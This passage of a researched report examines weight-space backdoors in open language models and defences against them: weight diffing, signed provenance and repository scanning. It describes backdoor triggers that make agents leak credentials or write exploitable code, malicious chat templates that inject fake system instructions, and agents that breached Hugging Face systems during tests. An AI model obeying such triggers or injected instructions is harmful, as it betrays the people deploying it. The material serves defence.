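A trusted copy of the original model makes detection much easier. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires such a copy.

Scanners raise false alarms partly because models without malicious functions also contain unusual neurons. Subtracting the original weights removes the oddities that were already there and leaves only the changes. If the publisher says the file is an exact copy, any difference shows that the claim is false, and a checksum from a trusted source is enough to detect one. A seven-neuron Lazarus edit changes only 21 lists of weights, three for each neuron.

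Many files on public repositories are fine-tuned versions, so some differences from the original weights are legitimate. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, fine-tuning changes each neuron's weights by about 1%, and an attacker completely rewrites seven neurons. The comparison then shows seven changes of around 100% and 11,993 of around 1%. For a compressed version, the defender can often repeat the published rounding procedure on the original and check that the result matches the file.

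Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model's weights with the originals but didn't measure how often this finds an edit hidden in a real fine-tuned model. It should work much less well against backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, because those changes can be small and widespread, like the changes from ordinary fine-tuning. If an attacker also reordered the neurons, the defender would have to match them up before comparing the weights. Shuffling weights to destroy hidden files creates the same problem, so defenders who do this should make the comparison first.

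The comparison also has to cover every component that affects the output. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor placed in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that some developers use to steer a language model while it runs. The altered autoencoder made language models insert unrequested code. The language models' own weights did not change, so comparing them with the originals would not have revealed the backdoor.

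Sometimes no trusted original is available for comparison. If a contractor plants a backdoor from the start of training, no clean version exists. If an insider adds one before the model's first release, the public "original" already contains it. The company might still have a clean internal copy, but outsiders could not check against it. The publisher of a fine-tuned model may refuse to name the model it came from, or name the wrong one.

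### Signed provenance

Comparing a model with its original weights requires knowing which file is the original, and digital signatures can help. A publisher can sign a record of where a model came from, which earlier model it derives from and how it was fine-tuned. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

Checking the file's signature protects against someone who alters the file on its way to the user, as long as the attacker doesn't have the signing key. It still works if an attacker takes over the download page, where they could replace both the file and a checksum posted beside it. The user needs to check the file again before running it, because someone could alter it after the first check.

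Like a checksum, a valid signature doesn't rule out a payload that was in the file when the publisher signed it. It also doesn't prove that the publisher described the training accurately. A company can reduce the risk of insider edits by signing each version during development and comparing it with the previous one to spot unexplained changes to a few neurons before release.

According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, Microsoft is developing several of these protections for Foundry, its platform for AI models. They include checks on a model's origin, a restriction to trusted publishers, cryptographic signatures and automated analysis of weights. The report gives no results for any of them.

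## Reports from public model repositories and deployed systems

When Microsoft announced the Lazarus attack on dormant neurons in November 2026, it said it had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security. That statement covers only one method and what one company can observe, but as of early December 2026, there also appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using any payload stored in a model's parameters against a real victim.

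Mada claims in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that backdoors in weights have already occurred in the wild. The example is PoisonGPT, which researchers published in 2023 to show that such an attack was possible.

### Malicious files on model repositories

Attackers upload malicious models, but in the documented cases the harmful part is outside the parameters. In May 2026, a repository on Hugging Face impersonated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded data-stealing malware onto Windows computers. The attack didn't depend on the weights and worked only if the user ran the script.

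The fake model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers may have inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy. Six more repositories contained a similar script.

In November 2026, the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can contain a *chat template*, a small script that formats the conversation before the model reads it.

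One account attached a Windows program to the end of two model files, after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model doesn't read. The chat template instructed the model to start every reply with a command that would extract and launch the program. The program ran only if the user pasted that command into a terminal. Like the EvilModel attack, this one needed something outside the model to extract the malware. But the attacker didn't have to fit the malware into the weights or sacrifice any accuracy, and antivirus and pickle scanners still raised no alert.

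The other account's three models targeted agents. When the user typed a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. To the user, this would look much like a backdoor in the weights, but malspark's tool can remove the malicious parts and rebuild the file with exactly the same weights. A defender can similarly test a suspicious model by running its weights with a trusted template. If the behaviour still appears on the same inputs, the template isn't the cause.

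The first account uploaded its files with harmless templates and added the malicious instructions a few days later, so someone who checked only the original templates would have missed them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has since disabled the five models, but that one copy was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

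### What scanners count and check

Counts of dangerous models vary widely because scanners check for different things. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. Its *4M Models Scanned* lists 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The scanner flags any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, so these figures include harmless files as well as attacks.

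JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) uses a stricter standard. The company identified 495 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code, such as programs that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025, so even if all 495 were among them, they would make up about one in 2,800. The malspark count of five is lower, but malspark's published tool checks only chat templates and data after the weights, so it would miss many of the attacks that JFrog counts.

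Hugging Face reruns its own malware scan whenever a repository changes, and also displays results from Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner looks for files that can run code when opened or used, and for archives that can write to places they shouldn't. It also looks for "architectural backdoors", which are built into the network's design rather than its weights. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds in a model file because such code is not always malicious.

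None of these checks covers altered weights, which Microsoft treats as a separate problem. Scanners can also miss ordinary malware. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that a repository's scans don't guarantee a file is safe.

Many organisations depend on these checks. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 security, development and operations staff, 53% of organisations ran AI models on their own systems in some form. Although 97% claimed to have certified model governance, only 40% had adopted tools to detect malicious software packages. JFrog sells such tools, so it has an interest in showing a need for them.

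### Demonstrations on public models

In 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues call the demonstration a public proof of concept and note that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

The researchers used *rank-one editing*, which adds a matrix of the form auᵀ to a layer's weights. The same kind of change can exploit a direction that ordinary inputs never take, but rank-one editing of facts usually targets weights that the model uses to recall the fact. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that someone can publish a tampered model that passes benchmarks, but weak evidence about unused parameters. The falsehood was also less well hidden than a secret trigger, because anyone who asked about that fact could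 come across it.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed how cheap tampering with AI models had become. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that would let attackers run their own commands, which took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

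Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 poisoned conversations it took to backdoor any of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents. The comparison is rough, because those agents had to learn to upload credentials when a date arrived, whereas a language model has probably seen plenty of insecure code and may need little training to write it. Digital Trends gives no attack success rate or clean test scores. Fine-tuning also doesn't show which parameters store the behaviour, so this experiment too provides little evidence about unused ones.

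Other researchers have built similar demonstrations:

- ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and saw its trigger, it handed over a project's credentials, Help Net Security reports.
- Mada fine-tuned backdoors into five open models with different designs, using small add-on weights. The backdoors inserted malicious code only when the models worked on particular software projects.
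- Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In one experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters.
- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an edit to about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 numbers. It took 332 seconds and made the model output a short, harmless marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the model's most likely next token never changed.

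The last two edits are very small, but a small edit doesn't necessarily use unused parameters. These demonstrations show that the attack is feasible and requires few resources, but they are not evidence that criminals or governments are using it.

### Rare attacks or poor detection

Such attacks may be rare, partly because attackers have easier options. The fake Privacy Filter needed only a copied description and a script, and the attackers could replace the malware without touching the repository. A backdoor in the weights takes more skill and has to produce the right output in whatever software the victim uses. It would make more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time, or whose victims never run unfamiliar scripts.

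The lack of confirmed cases also fits poor detection. If k models on public repositories contain a backdoor, and each independently has a chance q of someone finding and reporting it, then

P(no reports) = (1 − q)ᵏ

If one in 100,000 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories contained such a backdoor, there would be about 33. If each had a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of no reports would be only 3%, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there are fewer than 33. If each had a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance of no reports would be 72%, so a lack of reports would be very weak evidence.

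Nobody has measured how likely a real attack is to be discovered, but the chance is probably low. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* notes that developers may deploy a downloaded model without screening its weights. In their detection trial, Zeng and colleagues examined 103 public checkpoints, about 0.003% of the repositories on Hugging Face. The trial was not designed to find real attacks, since they assumed these checkpoints were clean and counted any flag on them as a false alarm. Even if all 103 were clean, up to about 3% of similar checkpoints could still contain edits, according to the 3/n rule.

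Victims might also misidentify the cause. If an agent uploads a password file, the logs will show the command but may not show why the agent issued it. An investigator might suspect *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, or an ordinary mistake. To find the true cause, someone would have to examine the weights or reproduce the behaviour with the same input.

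The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against widespread, conspicuous attacks than against a few careful ones. People would probably have noticed by now if a backdoor in popular models misfired often, but they might not have noticed one aimed at a single company or set to start in a future year.

### Whether the threat is overstated

Exabeam's Kevin Kirkwood also says in ITPro that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence", and that the term "sleeper agent" makes a supply-chain attack sound like something from a film, but he agrees that the research "warrants preparation". His colleague Gabrielle Hempel, who is more worried, argues that people have learned from decades of experience with software not to trust a program just because it behaves well in tests, and that the greater danger comes from giving models the authority to act.

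The two positions are compatible because Kirkwood mainly discusses how strong the evidence is, while Hempel discusses how much damage a successful attack could do. If an agent has access to passwords and production systems, cheap precautions against a rare attack can be worthwhile, but the same evidence may not justify an expensive audit of every model a company uses.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* criticizes the focus on open models, responding to Semgrep's argument that model weights can't be inspected properly. It points out that anyone with the weights can compare them with another copy or look for triggers, while customers of a closed model can't audit it independently and may not know when the provider replaces it. It also argues that a malicious fine-tuned version is a new file with a new checksum, so people who stick to the official release are unaffected.

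Outsiders can inspect an open model's weights, but someone still has to do the auditing. The official release also doesn't protect everyone, because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, people often run compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions instead. Closed models avoid the risk of an outsider uploading an altered copy, but an insider can still edit the weights, and customers have no way to check.

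### Advice to publishers and users

Government advice has so far been fairly general. Joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre mostly recommends standard checks on sources, files and performance. The performance testing added in March 2026 can catch a damaged model but is unlikely to expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

In a joint paper that Help Net Security covered in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". The paper says users should check a model file's signature and, if there isn't one, record the model's integrity as an open risk. It also recommends watching for changes to repositories and keeping controls that can be updated faster than the model, such as input and output filters.

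Signatures matter partly because intruders can break into repositories. OpenAI reported that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, during internal security tests with some safeguards disabled. Zeng and colleagues mention the incident but don't say that it affected any model files.

Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model's weights with the originals. They also ask repositories and vendors to audit weights with AI agents and to display each model's origin and audit status before download. Repositories, they add, should say plainly that a model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. Users should ask vendors which model they started from, what they changed and what evidence their audits produced. The fake Privacy Filter's download count shows that popularity is a poor substitute for this information.

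Microsoft's security team recommends that companies deploying agents repeat the comparison with the original weights after every update, according to Help Net Security. It also advises them to run generated code in isolation, restrict outgoing network connections and require human approval for risky commands. These restrictions can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. They would also have helped against the malicious chat templates, which can make an agent run an attacker's script without any change to its weights.
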